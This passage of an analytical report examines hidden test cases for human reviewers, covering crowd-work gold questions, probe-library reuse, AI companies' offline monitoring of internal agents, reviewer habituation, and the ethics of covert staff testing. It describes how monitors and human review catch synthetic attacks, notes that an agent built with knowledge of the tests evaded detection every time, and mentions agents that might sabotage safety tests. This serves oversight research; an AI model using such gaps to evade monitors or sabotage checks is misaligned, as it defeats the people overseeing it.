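A worker can also pass gold questions by pasting every question into a good chatbot. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 30% of crowd workers used a language model for a summarising task. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of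 whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed answers written by a model, usually from the style or from very fast completion. Others may have received such answers without noticing.

An AI respondent built for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) passed 99.8% of quality checks, but estimates of how many survey responses are fully automated vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a 2026 study in which fewer than 1% of responses from 12 survey companies seemed to come from a machine, compared with 16% from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The survey company Prolific funded that study, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check its detection tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues,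 2026) found that 6% to 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed at least one of five AI-detection tests, as did 2.4% of people tested in person. Some failures may be people who pasted in answers.

The same paper gives good evidence for keeping tests secret. Experts who didn't know the tests built six AI agents, and the tests detected all of them. An expert who knew the tests built an agent that escaped detection every time, although it was slow and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests.

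A reviewer of AI systems with sixty escalations waiting may well ask a chatbot to read the log, even though reviewers don't work anonymously as survey-takers do. The detection rate then partly measures the chatbot, which may miss the same faults as the AI monitor. A chatbot that stores earlier cases could also recognise a repeated probe that the reviewer has forgotten. If the company allows chatbots, it should record when reviewers use them and test reviewer and chatbot together.

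Decisions such as "approve" and "block" have no writing style, so detecting copied ones takes another method. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking a model the same questions, grouping them by the model's answer, and comparing workers within each group. Suppose a chatbot calls 100 escalations harmless. Two reviewers who read the files will tend to object to the same few, while two who copied the chatbot will object to none and score near zero, because their agreement adds nothing to the chatbot's answer. The method needs two people per case, and it may fail against people who mix their own judgement with the model's in more complicated ways.

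### How quickly a probe library repeats

Suppose a reviewer gets five probes a week, drawn at random from a library of 200. After n probes, the expected number of different ones is:

different probes seen = 200 × (1 − (199/200)ⁿ)

After a year, n is 260, and the reviewer has seen about 146 different probes. The other 114 were repeats, most of them in the second half of the year.

| Quarter | Share the reviewer has seen before | Share that someone in a team of five has seen before | Measured detection rate |
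| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 14% | 51% | 63% |
| Second | 38% | 90% | 68% |
| Third | 55% | 98% | 71% |
| Fourth | 68% | over 99% | 74% |

The last column is for a reviewer who really catches 60% of problems, recognises half of the probes they have seen before, and answers the recognised ones correctly. Their measured rate rises by 11 percentage points in a year even though they become no more vigilant, and a manager could easily mistake the rise for the effect of training.

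The problem gets much worse when reviewers tell each other about the probes. A team of five sees 1,300 probes a year, and someone on the team has already seen about 1,100 of them. Colleagues are likely to mention the memorable cases, though they won't discuss every one.

The software could refuse to show anyone the same probe twice, as Figure Eight did. The library would then last each reviewer 40 weeks. But after 13 weeks, about 79% of the probes still new to a given reviewer would already have been seen by at least one of the four colleagues. Appen gives no more work to people who have seen every test question, but an employer with permanent staff could hardly do that.

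The manufacturer tests less often. Its eight probes a week are shared among five reviewers, so each reviewer gets about 83 a year. If the probes came from a library of 200, only about 15 of those 83 would be ones the reviewer had already seen.

### Making new probes from real cases

In 2011 Oleson and colleagues proposed *programmatic gold*, which generates new questions by altering real items so that the right answer is known. The manufacturer's edited escalations work the same way. The control team could produce dozens of probes from one file, with different suppliers, amounts and dates.

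Changing only such details gives less protection than the number of files suggests. Checco and colleagues warn that people who pool their knowledge can still match questions that differ only in a small part. If the library's 200 files are 40 stories in five versions each, about 220 of a reviewer's 260 probes in a year will repeat a story the reviewer has already seen. The team should therefore measure the library's size by the number of distinct stories.

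It should also vary where the fault is, what kind it is and whether there is one. A reviewer who remembers that the Harlow case involved a wrong supplier will wrongly block the harmless version, in which a finance company correctly receives the payment. But a reviewer who recognises the story as a test can still read it with extra care, so the detection rate may be too high.

### Detecting memorised answers

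Reviewers who decide old probes faster and more accurately than new ones have probably memorised some of them, unless the old probes are simply easier. To rule that out, the control team can build a batch of 100 probes, put a random half into use and lock the other half away for six months. It then shows reviewers both halves during the same weeks. The halves should be about equally difficult, and the reviewers and their workload are the same, so a clearly better score on the half already in use suggests that reviewers remember those probes or have heard about them from each other. If reviewers do equally well on both halves and better than six months ago, they have probably become better at finding faults.

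If reviewers are telling each other about a probe, it shows in the scores of those seeing it for the first time. When first-time reviewers do better on a probe in its sixth month than first-time reviewers did in its first, but no better than before on the half of the probes held in reserve, someone has probably told them about it.

Decision times can reveal a difference between old and new probes sooner than detection rates can. If decision times have a standard deviation of two minutes, about 63 probes of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting a one-minute difference. The manufacturer could collect these in 16 weeks, but would need more than a year to show a rise in the detection rate from 70% to 85%.

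Workers in Checco and colleagues' experiment spent longer on questions they knew were tests, because the signal that identified a test didn't reveal its answer. People who remember the answer should be faster. The two effects can cancel out in an average, so the team should look at each probe's times separately. It should use these times to judge the probe library and not the staff, since Checco and colleagues warn that speed checks can penalise honest people who work quickly.

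### Limiting reuse and what it costs

The most reliable protection is to use each probe only once. The manufacturer would need 416 new cases a year, half of them harmless. If writing a case and having two accountants check the answer takes three hours, the year's cases would take 1,248 hours, or about 36 weeks of one person's time. Showing each probe to two reviewers in the same week would halve the work and leave reviewers little time to tell each other about it. Airports can reuse a picture of a weapon for longer because it appears in a different bag each time.

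Cost is also a problem in crowd work. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a labelling job. They also tried showing the least-used gold questions first, which is cheaper, but it made no significant difference.

Few people should be able to open the library of test cases, whatever its size. Each author needs to see only their own cases, and nobody should paste a test case into a chat assistant that reviewers also use. The supplier database can also reveal the test cases if a search for recently created suppliers returns all the invented ones together.

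Feedback is harder to restrict because reviewers learn from it. Appen lets customers hide the answers to test questions so that workers can't identify the tests and pass them on. But the workers then lose the training. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) considers gold questions that workers can see are tests. The manufacturer could combine the two approaches by measuring reviewers with secret probes and using retired probes as marked training cases.

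New probes also make results harder to compare over time, because one batch may be harder than the next. Within a year, the team can avoid this by building all the probes at once and randomly dividing them into four quarterly sets, which should then be about equally difficult. However, the probes' style may look dated if the manufacturer upgrades its agent in the meantime. When the next batch arrives, the manufacturer will have too few probes to measure the difference in difficulty reliably, so it should mark the change of batch on its control chart and treat any jump at that point with suspicion.

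## What AI companies report about their human reviewers

Crowd-work platforms have tested their workers with hidden questions for years, but the companies that build the most advanced AI systems had published no such test of their own reviewers by November 2026. That month, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research collected these companies' disclosures about human review, most of which came from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, wrote in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that it knew of no other company that had published anything about this kind of monitoring.

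### How many cases people see

Both companies use AI agents for their own research and engineering. Anthropic had about 30,000 of them running at any one time in August 2026. People can't read everything that so many agents do, so the companies use *offline monitoring*, in which AI monitors read the record of an agent's work after the agent has acted.

Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts each week. An automated filter removes likely false alarms, an AI model summarises the rest, and about 50 transcripts, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, reach a person. The reviewers are researchers in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted, according to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that analysed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

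The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand. From that rate, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. People read about one in every one to two million. OpenAI's figures, from March 2026, imply that people review between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the records of its internal coding agents. The two sets of figures cover different activity and are five months apart, so OpenAI's higher rate is not evidence that it checks its agents more carefully.

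Reviewing 50 transcripts, though a tiny share, could be enough for good oversight if serious misconduct is very rare and the software picks out the right ones. The published figures don't show whether the software picks the right transcripts, or how many of the 50 contain a real problem.

Anthropic says its reviews almost always take place within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. OpenAI has described an incident in which its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent ran for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

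Pistillo and colleagues also consider what would happen if one incident produced 5,000 flags. At 50 reviews a week, clearing them would take almost two years. Reviewers would surely work faster in an emergency, but they would probably read less carefully, so a detection rate measured in quiet weeks would be a poor guide to their performance in an emergency.

### What the companies have tested

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned AI might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but, as GovAI points out, not how many of them pass the later filtering and reach a person. The flag rate is therefore only an upper limit on the share of attacks the whole system catches.

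OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI objects that this result shows little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Because the employees' flags are the standard for comparison, the result also can't reveal problems that both they and the monitor missed.

Human reviewers make the final judgement. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Either company may have run small or private tests, since Anthropic says only that it did not run extensive ones.

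The summarising step is worth testing separately. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic described an earlier version of the method, used to monitor how people use its models. An AI model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. If a summary leaves out the one suspicious command, a reviewer who relies on it will miss the problem, however attentive they are. A company could show reviewers the same planted transcript with and without the summary to find out whether the summary or the reviewer is at fault.

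At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its advanced agents. This closes gaps in monitoring but probably also produces more flags. Unless Anthropic also adds reviewers, people will see an even smaller share of those flags.

### Rising approvals in code review

Researchers can also study reviewers' past decisions without planting test cases. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Habituation at the Gate*, using reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. An agent proposes a change, called a *pull request*, and a person approves it, asks for changes or just comments. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals and who made 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months of 2025.

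Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. About 52% of the reviewers approved more often in the second half, 28% approved less often, and the rest didn't change. The difference was larger between the very first and very last reviews.

| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
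| Proposals sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people look less closely after many good experiences. Reviewers whose approval rates rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rates stayed level wrote about as many comments as before. The proposals didn't get smaller, so they probably didn't get easier to check. The projects also didn't become more lenient with everyone. Their approval rate for proposals written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for those written by agents rose from 30.7% to about 39%.

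However, the study didn't measure the quality of the agents' code. All four main agents received updates during 2025. If their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and would also have found less to comment on. The comparison with human work can't rule this out, because better agents would raise approvals of agents' code without changing approvals of human code.

The other checks have similar weaknesses. Yu and colleagues calculated that approvals rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the date, but the two are hard to separate because each person's later reviews also have later dates. The rise was statistically clear for only one agent, GitHub Copilot, though people who reviewed several agents tended to become more lenient with most of them. The median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time before anyone opened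 the proposal, so it doesn't show how long people spent reading.

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 proposals at the start of a year and 1,000 more at the end, and never rejects a sound one.

| Period | Faulty proposals | Faulty proposals caught | All proposals approved | Faulty proposals approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the year | 200 | 160 | 840 | 40 |
| End, if the agent has improved | 100 | 80 | 920 | 20 |
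| End, if the reviewer has become careless | 200 | 80 | 920 | 120 |

The approval rate rises from 84% to 92% whether the agent improves or the reviewer becomes careless, and comments would probably fall in both cases. But the number of faulty proposals that get through halves in the first case and triples in the second. The project could distinguish the two by planting 100 equally difficult faults in each period. The reviewer would catch about 80 at the start. At the end, they would catch about 80 again if the agent had improved, and about 40 if they had become careless.

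Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone re-check long runs of approvals. Rotation seems sensible, but long runs are weak evidence of careless reviewing when problems are rare. At the manufacturer with the purchasing agent, 1% of cases contain a problem, so even a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of approving any given 100 cases in a row.

These findings only partly apply to safety reviewers at AI companies. The people in the study maintained public software and looked mainly for bugs, whereas safety reviewers see cases that a monitor has already flagged as suspicious. Agents have also improved a great deal since the first half of 2025, so reviewers have better reasons to trust them and fewer chances to notice a fault.

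### What each proposed measure would show

Several groups want companies to measure their reviewers with planted cases, but their measures answer different questions.

| Proposal | Where the planted case enters | What the company would measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pistillo and colleagues, on review | Anywhere in the agents' activity | Share missed by both monitors and people |
| Pistillo and colleagues, on major decisions | A flawed proposal to the person who must authorise it | Share that the person overrides |
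| GovAI | The start of the monitoring system | Share that reaches people, and share of those that people report |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The output of an agent that a person is using | Whether that person notices the error |
| Reid and colleagues | The reviewers' normal work | Detection rate, as one sign that the workload is too high |

Suppose two AI companies each plant 100 harmful transcripts among their agents' work. At the first, 40 reach reviewers, who report 30 of them. At the second, 75 reach reviewers, who also report 30. Both companies would have the same overall miss rate, the measure Pistillo and colleagues propose, of 70%. Readers could see from GovAI's two figures that reviewers report 75% of the planted transcripts they see at the first company and 40% at the second. The first company needs better monitors or filters, while the second needs to find out what is wrong with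 its human review.

The overall rate still has the advantage of accounting for unmonitored activity. GovAI's two shares cover only transcripts that enter the monitoring system, so a company could do well on both while leaving much of its agents' activity unmonitored. GovAI therefore asks companies to report the monitored share too, for each type of use. If a company published all three figures, outsiders could calculate the overall rate.

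Neither group lists the false alarm rate among its measures. The omission matters more than usual at Anthropic, where reviewers see only 50 transcripts a week and could easily report every one.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the major decisions that only people may make, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. They also want companies to plant flawed proposals among these decisions to see whether managers reject them. They cite Anthropic's trial of whether people defer to an agent's advice, but both options in that trial were defensible, so it doesn't show how often people would accept a bad one.

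A detection rate would be hard to measure for a company's largest decisions, such as whether to start a training run. A company may make only a few of these a year, and if a senior manager approved a fake training run, hundreds of people might start work on it before anyone could tell them it was a test. Companies could instead plant errors in routine requests, such as those for more computing power, and rehearse the largest decisions in announced exercises.

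Mitchell and colleagues focus more on the individual reviewer. They call a planted error a *canary* and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break is a proportionate response to a single miss, but retraining usually isn't. A reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors has an 89% chance of missing at least one of ten, so a company that retrained reviewers after every miss would soon retrain nearly all of them.

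Reid and colleagues suggest tracking the detection rate as a sign of overload. They also suggest a different test, in which reviewers reconstruct how several agents completed a piece of work. The reviewers explain what happened, why, what evidence the agents used and where a person could have stepped in, and the company records how accurate the reviewers are and how long they take. Reviewers know that this is a test, so it measures understanding rather than everyday attention. But one session gives much more information than whether a reviewer caught a single hidden test case, which makes it useful for a small team.

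### Cost and the number of reviewers

The extra work is a weak objection to hidden tests at the largest companies. They already write synthetic attacks for their monitors, and could adapt some for human reviewers after checking that the attacks look real to a person. Reviewing two or three extra transcripts a week, at about an hour each, is little work for a company with tens of thousands of agents. Offline review happens after the agent has acted, so the tests wouldn't slow the agents down. The work would be harder to justify at a smaller company that had to write every case from scratch.

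The number of reviewers is a more serious problem. If planted cases equalled 5% of Anthropic's 50 weekly reviews, the company would collect about 130 results in a year. At a detection rate of 80%, the 95% interval would run from about 72% to 86%. That is precise enough to show whether human review works at all, and it would give people outside the company far more information than they have now, but it is too imprecise to reveal a modest decline within the year.

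A small team also makes it hard to keep the test cases secret from reviewers. AI control researchers are the obvious choice to write synthetic attacks, but at Anthropic they are also the reviewers. The company would have to separate the two jobs or bring in outsiders to write the cases. If only a few people review transcripts, publishing the team's detection rate comes close to publishing their individual scores. This is one of the risks Mitchell and colleagues have in mind when they call such tests a form of workplace surveillance.

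### Redaction and gaming

Anthropic leaves some information out of its public risk reports for two reasons, according to its April 2026 risk update: the text could help people misuse its models, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. The August report left out specific weaknesses in the company's monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, this omission keeps them out of search engines and future models' training data, and is reasonable but a notable gap in transparency.

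The same argument applies to planted cases, but it is much weaker for the results. A company can publish its detection rate, false alarm rate and number of cases without revealing any of the cases. A very low detection rate might encourage someone to try to get past the reviewers, but it wouldn't show them what the reviewers overlook.

Redaction also doesn't hide information from the reviewers being tested. Anthropic made the text it redacted in April available to its technical employees, who presumably include its reviewers. It would therefore have to keep planted cases out of the internal version of its reports too.

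Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies could report confidentially to the government. They want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an American government body, to set up a task force that would write a common standard. Independent experts or government assessors would check the companies' figures. Such access is currently limited. The evaluation organisation METR carried out a study of Anthropic that Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment so far, but the public version left out most of the decisive evidence.

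Outside checks are important because a company that writes its own test can make the test easy. GovAI therefore asks that synthetic attacks resemble those a misaligned AI might attempt. Nobody has seen many such attacks, so experts will disagree about what a realistic one looks like. A company could, in good faith, choose attacks that are easy to spot and report that its reviewers catch 95% of them.

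Comparing detection rates between companies is even harder, because a company that reports 70% may have written harder cases than one that reports 90%. An outside organisation could write cases of similar difficulty for both, fitted to each company's logs. Apollo has already planted failures in agents' logs to test both companies' monitors and could extend this work to the reviewers, though it would stand to gain from a rule that required such tests. Until somebody does this, a regulator who receives a detection rate should also ask who wrote the cases, how many the company withdrew afterwards, and whether the reviewers had seen any of them before.

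## Disputed cases and rules on testing staff without telling them

Every hidden test misleads the people who take it, if only for the few minutes they spend on a fake case. Airport screeners and Houston's analysts at least know that such tests take place. Two other tests, in 2020, caused public anger. One was given to people who had never agreed to any testing, and the other included a promise of money to the people being tested.

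### Faulty patches for Linux

Anyone can propose a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, by sending a *patch* to the developers who maintain it. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent several patches that seemed to fix small problems, but three of them would have introduced new bugs. The researchers used two anonymous Gmail addresses, and the maintainers didn't know that these three patches were faulty or part of a study.

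None of the three faulty patches entered the kernel. However, the maintainers may have rejected them for reasons unrelated to the bugs, according to a statement by the program committee of IEEE S&P (2021), a leading security conference. Three rejections out of three are also compatible with a long-run rejection rate as low as 44%, so the experiment measured very little.

The conference had accepted the resulting paper, which its four reviewers placed in the top 5% of submissions. One reviewer briefly mentioned an ethical concern, but nobody followed up. After outsiders complained in November 2020, the conference told the researchers to consult their university's institutional review board, the committee that checks research on people. The board decided that the study wasn't research on human subjects. The program committee later found that the board had received too little detail, and said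 it had been a mistake to offer to accept a ruling made after the experiment.

The dispute escalated in April 2021, when Aditya Pakki, a member of the same research group, sent more poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, thought they were another test. He prepared to remove 190 earlier changes from university addresses and set aside 68 more for manual review (Edge, 2021, *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*). He also told maintainers to reject the university's future patches by default. In a letter quoted in TechRadar's *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel*, Mike Dolan of the Linux Foundation called it unethical to experiment on people without their consent.

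But the April patches weren't a test. The researchers had sent them in good faith, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). In *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, the developer Pavel Machek (2021) pointed out that on 29 April Kroah-Hartman was still describing the university's patches as "bad faith", and asked whether the developers owed the researchers an apology too.

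A covert test can harm people who had nothing to do with it, because honest mistakes start to look like more tests. The ban applied to everyone at the university. Another maintainer, Guenter Roeck, said the affair had made him much less willing to accept small fixes from strangers. The clean-up also took far more work than the original patches. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the Linux Foundation's advisory board had thanked 85 developers for re-reviewing the university's code.

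The researchers apologised in a letter that Kroah-Hartman's *Re: An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) quotes in full. They said they hadn't asked for permission because the maintainers would then have looked out for the faulty patches. This is a real difficulty, but a few senior developers who weren't reviewing the patches could have approved the study and stopped it if something went wrong. In Houston, certain police officers similarly know about the fake cases that carry their names.

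The program committee judged the study by the Menlo Report, a 2012 American statement of ethical principles for computer research. The committee found that the researchers had violated the autonomy of the people affected and had not properly weighed risks against benefits. It also discussed the deception and the lack of debriefing. It thought an experiment on a simulated software project would have had at least as much scientific value. That is debatable, since people may look harder for faults when they know they are in an experiment. But the study used only three faulty patches, so the real setting added little useful evidence.

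The researchers withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it. The conference then set up a permanent ethics committee that could reject papers regardless of their technical merit. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) attributes some of the field's recent interest in ethics to this case. Kernel developers also wrote rules for researchers, first proposed in the Linux kernel mailing list's *Documentation/process* (2022). Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines*, researchers may study developers only if the developers opt in. Developers have agreed to receive patches sent in good faith, but not deliberately faulty ones.

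One LWN reader compared the faulty patches with the fake phishing emails that his employer regularly sends to staff. Another replied that a senior manager will have authorised those emails, and that employees have probably accepted terms that allow such checks. This distinction between testing employees and testing volunteers is sound, though accepting the terms is weak consent when refusing them could cost someone the job. It means that the manufacturer can plant a fault in its own review queue, but would repeat Minnesota's mistake if it sent faulty code to a public project to see what volunteers would catch.

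### GoDaddy's fake bonus

On 14 December 2020 the web company GoDaddy emailed employees an offer of a $650 holiday bonus. To receive it, they had to select their location and enter their details by the end of the week. Two days later, its chief security officer told about 500 people that they had failed a phishing test and had to retake a training course, according to The Copper Courier (2020), an Arizona news site. The company had laid off or reassigned hundreds of employees that year. The Hill's *GoDaddy uses fake holiday bonus notification to test employees on email phishing* (2020) reported that it had also already told staff there would be no bonus.

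GoDaddy tested its own employees, so no outsider was experimenting on them, but employees and social media users still objected to the bait, a fake Christmas bonus. GoDaddy apologised for being insensitive but added that the test had imitated real attacks, according to the Inquirer's *GoDaddy apologizes for fake Christmas bonus email security test* (2020). Tribune Publishing, an American newspaper company, had made the same mistake in September by promising bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000. It said the test was part of a regular programme and apologised for the choice of topic.

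GoDaddy was right that criminals offer fake bonuses, but a realistic test doesn't have to use every trick they use. A fake parcel notice would also have shown who clicks on suspicious links, and staff wouldn't have spent two days expecting a bonus that didn't exist.

People who write probes for reviewers of AI systems could make a similar mistake. A log in which an agent finds a plan to dismiss the review team would look important, and so would one in which a real colleague appears to be stealing, but either would upset the reviewer until they learned it was a test. Before using a story, the control team should consider whether believing it for a day would distress a reviewer, and choose another if it would.

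### A fictitious manuscript for medical reviewers

In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues reported a test of peer reviewers, the outside experts who check papers before a journal publishes them. They had sent reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a manuscript describing an invented drug trial, without telling them it was fictitious. The manuscript contained ten major errors. The journal had approved the test, and its editor was one of the researchers. About two-thirds of the 203 doctors who reviewed the manuscript failed to notice that its results didn't support its conclusions.

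A later study at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, added nine major and five minor errors to each of three real papers. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper and found, on average, between 2.6 and 3.0 of the major errors, or about 30%. This probably understates their ability, because a reviewer who has found three fatal errors may recommend rejection without looking for more. Even so, a scientific paper is more like an agent's log than an X-ray is, since reviewing a paper or a log requires following a long argument and noticing where it goes wrong.

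The fictitious manuscript doesn't seem to have caused a dispute like the one over Linux. The journal was responsible for the review process it tested, and the study reported the reviewers' results as a group. The main drawback was the reviewers' lost time. If each review took two hours, the doctors spent about 400 hours on a fake paper. Journal reviewers are usually unpaid, so they have a stronger complaint about wasted time than paid employees do.

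### Whether phishing tests change behaviour

Companies often defend simulated phishing as training. An employee who clicks on the fake link immediately sees a page that explains the mistake, a method called *embedded training*. Large field trials give little evidence that this makes people much more careful, and so little support for the claim that the deception benefits them.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight months they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. Having recently completed the compulsory annual security course made no significant difference to how often employees fell for the emails. Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, reports that embedded training reduced failures in the trial by only 1.7 percentage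 points.

One reason may be that few people study the training page. HR Dive, a news site for personnel managers, reported that about 75% of employees spent a minute or less on it and a third closed it without using the material.

The results also show why it is unfair to judge someone by one mistake. Over the ten campaigns, 56% of employees clicked on at least one malicious link, according to SC Media UK's *Research*. The last column of the table shows the results expected if everyone had been equally likely to fail each test.

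| Number of failed tests | Share of employees | Share expected if all were equally likely to fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one | 56% | 56% |
| At least two | More than 25% | 18% |
| At least three | Nearly 10% | 4% |

Repeated failures were more common than chance would explain, so some employees were probably more vulnerable than others. But a single failure did little to identify them, since most of their colleagues had also failed a test.

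*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) tested more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Embedded training didn't make them more resistant to phishing, and it sometimes made them more susceptible. But when employees could report suspicious emails, the company detected new phishing campaigns quickly. Employees kept reporting over a long period, and the extra work for the company was acceptable.

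*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports the opposite result on training, a 52% fall in susceptibility within six to eight months. The contrast with the San Diego trial is smaller than it looks, because 52% is a relative change and the trial's 1.7 points is an absolute one. If the failure rate ended near 4%, as it did after a year in the 2025 study, a 52% fall would be about four points. The paper also reports that its design did not fully rule out other causes. Changes in staff can easily affect the result, because new employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of successful phishing attempts. Employees may also have learned to recognise the company's simulated emails rather than phishing in general.

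These results suggest that the manufacturer shouldn't promise its reviewers that probes will train them. Phishing tests are only a rough comparison, because an email interrupts someone's real work, whereas finding faults is a reviewer's job. Reviewers could also learn more from an hour with the files than employees do from a page they close after a few seconds. But measurement is the stronger justification for probes, and it requires only enough of them to estimate the detection rate.

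*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that the benefit of embedded training came from the regular reminder of the threat, not from the training material. Delayed training worked as well as immediate training, and rewards didn't improve behaviour. This suggests that companies could keep their probes secret until a monthly debriefing without losing the benefit, though the study concerned phishing emails and not long files.

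### What data protection authorities recommend

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. In May 2026 it published the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment list for institutions that use automated decisions. In it, the EDPS recommends regular "anomaly injections" to keep operators attentive, with a record of how accurately and quickly they respond. It recommends these tests only where they can take place "without adversely affecting operator performance or impacting individuals".

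A strict reading of the first half of that condition could exclude almost any test, because every probe takes some attention from real cases. A more practical reading is that testing must not make reviewers worse at their work. The manufacturer could check this by comparing how long real escalations wait, and how long reviewers spend on them, in weeks with and without probes. "Individuals" presumably means the people affected by the decisions, who are safe if the software keeps probe decisions out of the real systems. But reviewers are individuals too, and a cruel probe affects them.

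Other items on the list would make hidden tests fairer. The EDPS wants failures to lead to a search for causes, "not scapegoating", and wants a maximum workload for operators per shift. It also recommends testing how people decide without the system's help. That test would be announced, and it could show whether reviewers still have the skills to disagree with the system.

Britain's ICO makes a weaker recommendation. It presents "mystery shopping" exercises only as an option to consider, while it lists manageable caseloads, adequate training and a log of overridden decisions among the ways to meet its expectations. The exercises it describes are also narrower than a probe programme, because the organisation gives misleading information when the reviewer disagrees with the AI, apparently to see whether the reviewer holds to a sound judgement. Neither authority says whether staff should know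 about the tests in advance.

### Employment law and research ethics

The advice from these authorities is mainly meant to protect the people an AI system makes decisions about. A reviewer's own rights depend on employment and privacy law, which differs between countries. In the EU, a record of which reviewer missed which probe is personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation normally requires employers to tell staff what data they collect and why. An employer can do this without revealing which cases are tests, but can hardly avoid disclosing that tests exist.

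French labour law explicitly bars employers from collecting personal information about an employee through a system they haven't told the employee about. In Germany, the Works Constitution Act gives the works council, a body elected by the staff, a say in introducing technical systems that monitor behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, which would almost certainly include software that scores reviewers. A German manufacturer with a works council would therefore need the council's agreement, or a decision by a conciliation board, before using its first hidden test case.

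Courts sometimes accept secret monitoring when the employer has a specific reason for it. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket manager had noticed large losses of stock and filmed the tills with hidden cameras for ten days. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the cashiers' privacy, because the manager had reasonable grounds to suspect serious theft and the filming was limited in area and duration. A company that suspected a reviewer of taking bribes to approve payments could probably use a similar argument for a short covert test. A permanent secret programme whose only purpose was to calculate an average would be much harder to defend.

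Research ethics imposes separate conditions. The Common Rule, which governs most federally funded US research on people, lets a review board waive consent if the risk is minimal and the research couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. The waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and researchers must inform them afterwards where appropriate. The American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids deceiving people about research that is likely to cause severe emotional distress, and it requires researchers to explain any deception by the end of data collection.

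A company that tests reviewers only to manage its own work is usually not doing research in this sense. The test can become research if the company designs it to answer a general question, for example in a joint study with a university. The review board should then see the full plan before the company sends the first probe. After the Minnesota case, the IEEE S&P committee concluded that a board's approval may not be enough, because review boards may not know the particular risks of computer research.

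### Whether the usual compromise is good enough

Most of these rules lead to the same compromise, in which the company announces the programme but not which cases are tests, debriefs reviewers afterwards, and scores teams before individuals. This still deceives people, so the company needs a good reason to do it.

The best reason to test reviewers without telling them is the harm that poor review does to people outside the company. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes Robodebt, an Australian system that compared tax data with welfare recipients' reported income and sent out debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but many did not review them properly. Management had set targets for volume rather than accuracy. A few planted notices with obvious errors could have revealed the problem early, but the results would have needed to reach someone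 above the managers who set the targets, and retraining the employees would have been pointless.

The manufacturer's case is less serious, but the calculation is similar. If the queue contains 52 wrong payments a quarter, reviewers who catch 82% of them miss about nine, while reviewers who catch 60% miss about 21. The probes take 48 minutes of staff time a week and can roughly distinguish these two catch rates. A missed fault could do far more damage when an AI agent could sabotage a safety test, so the case for testing reviewers is stronger there.

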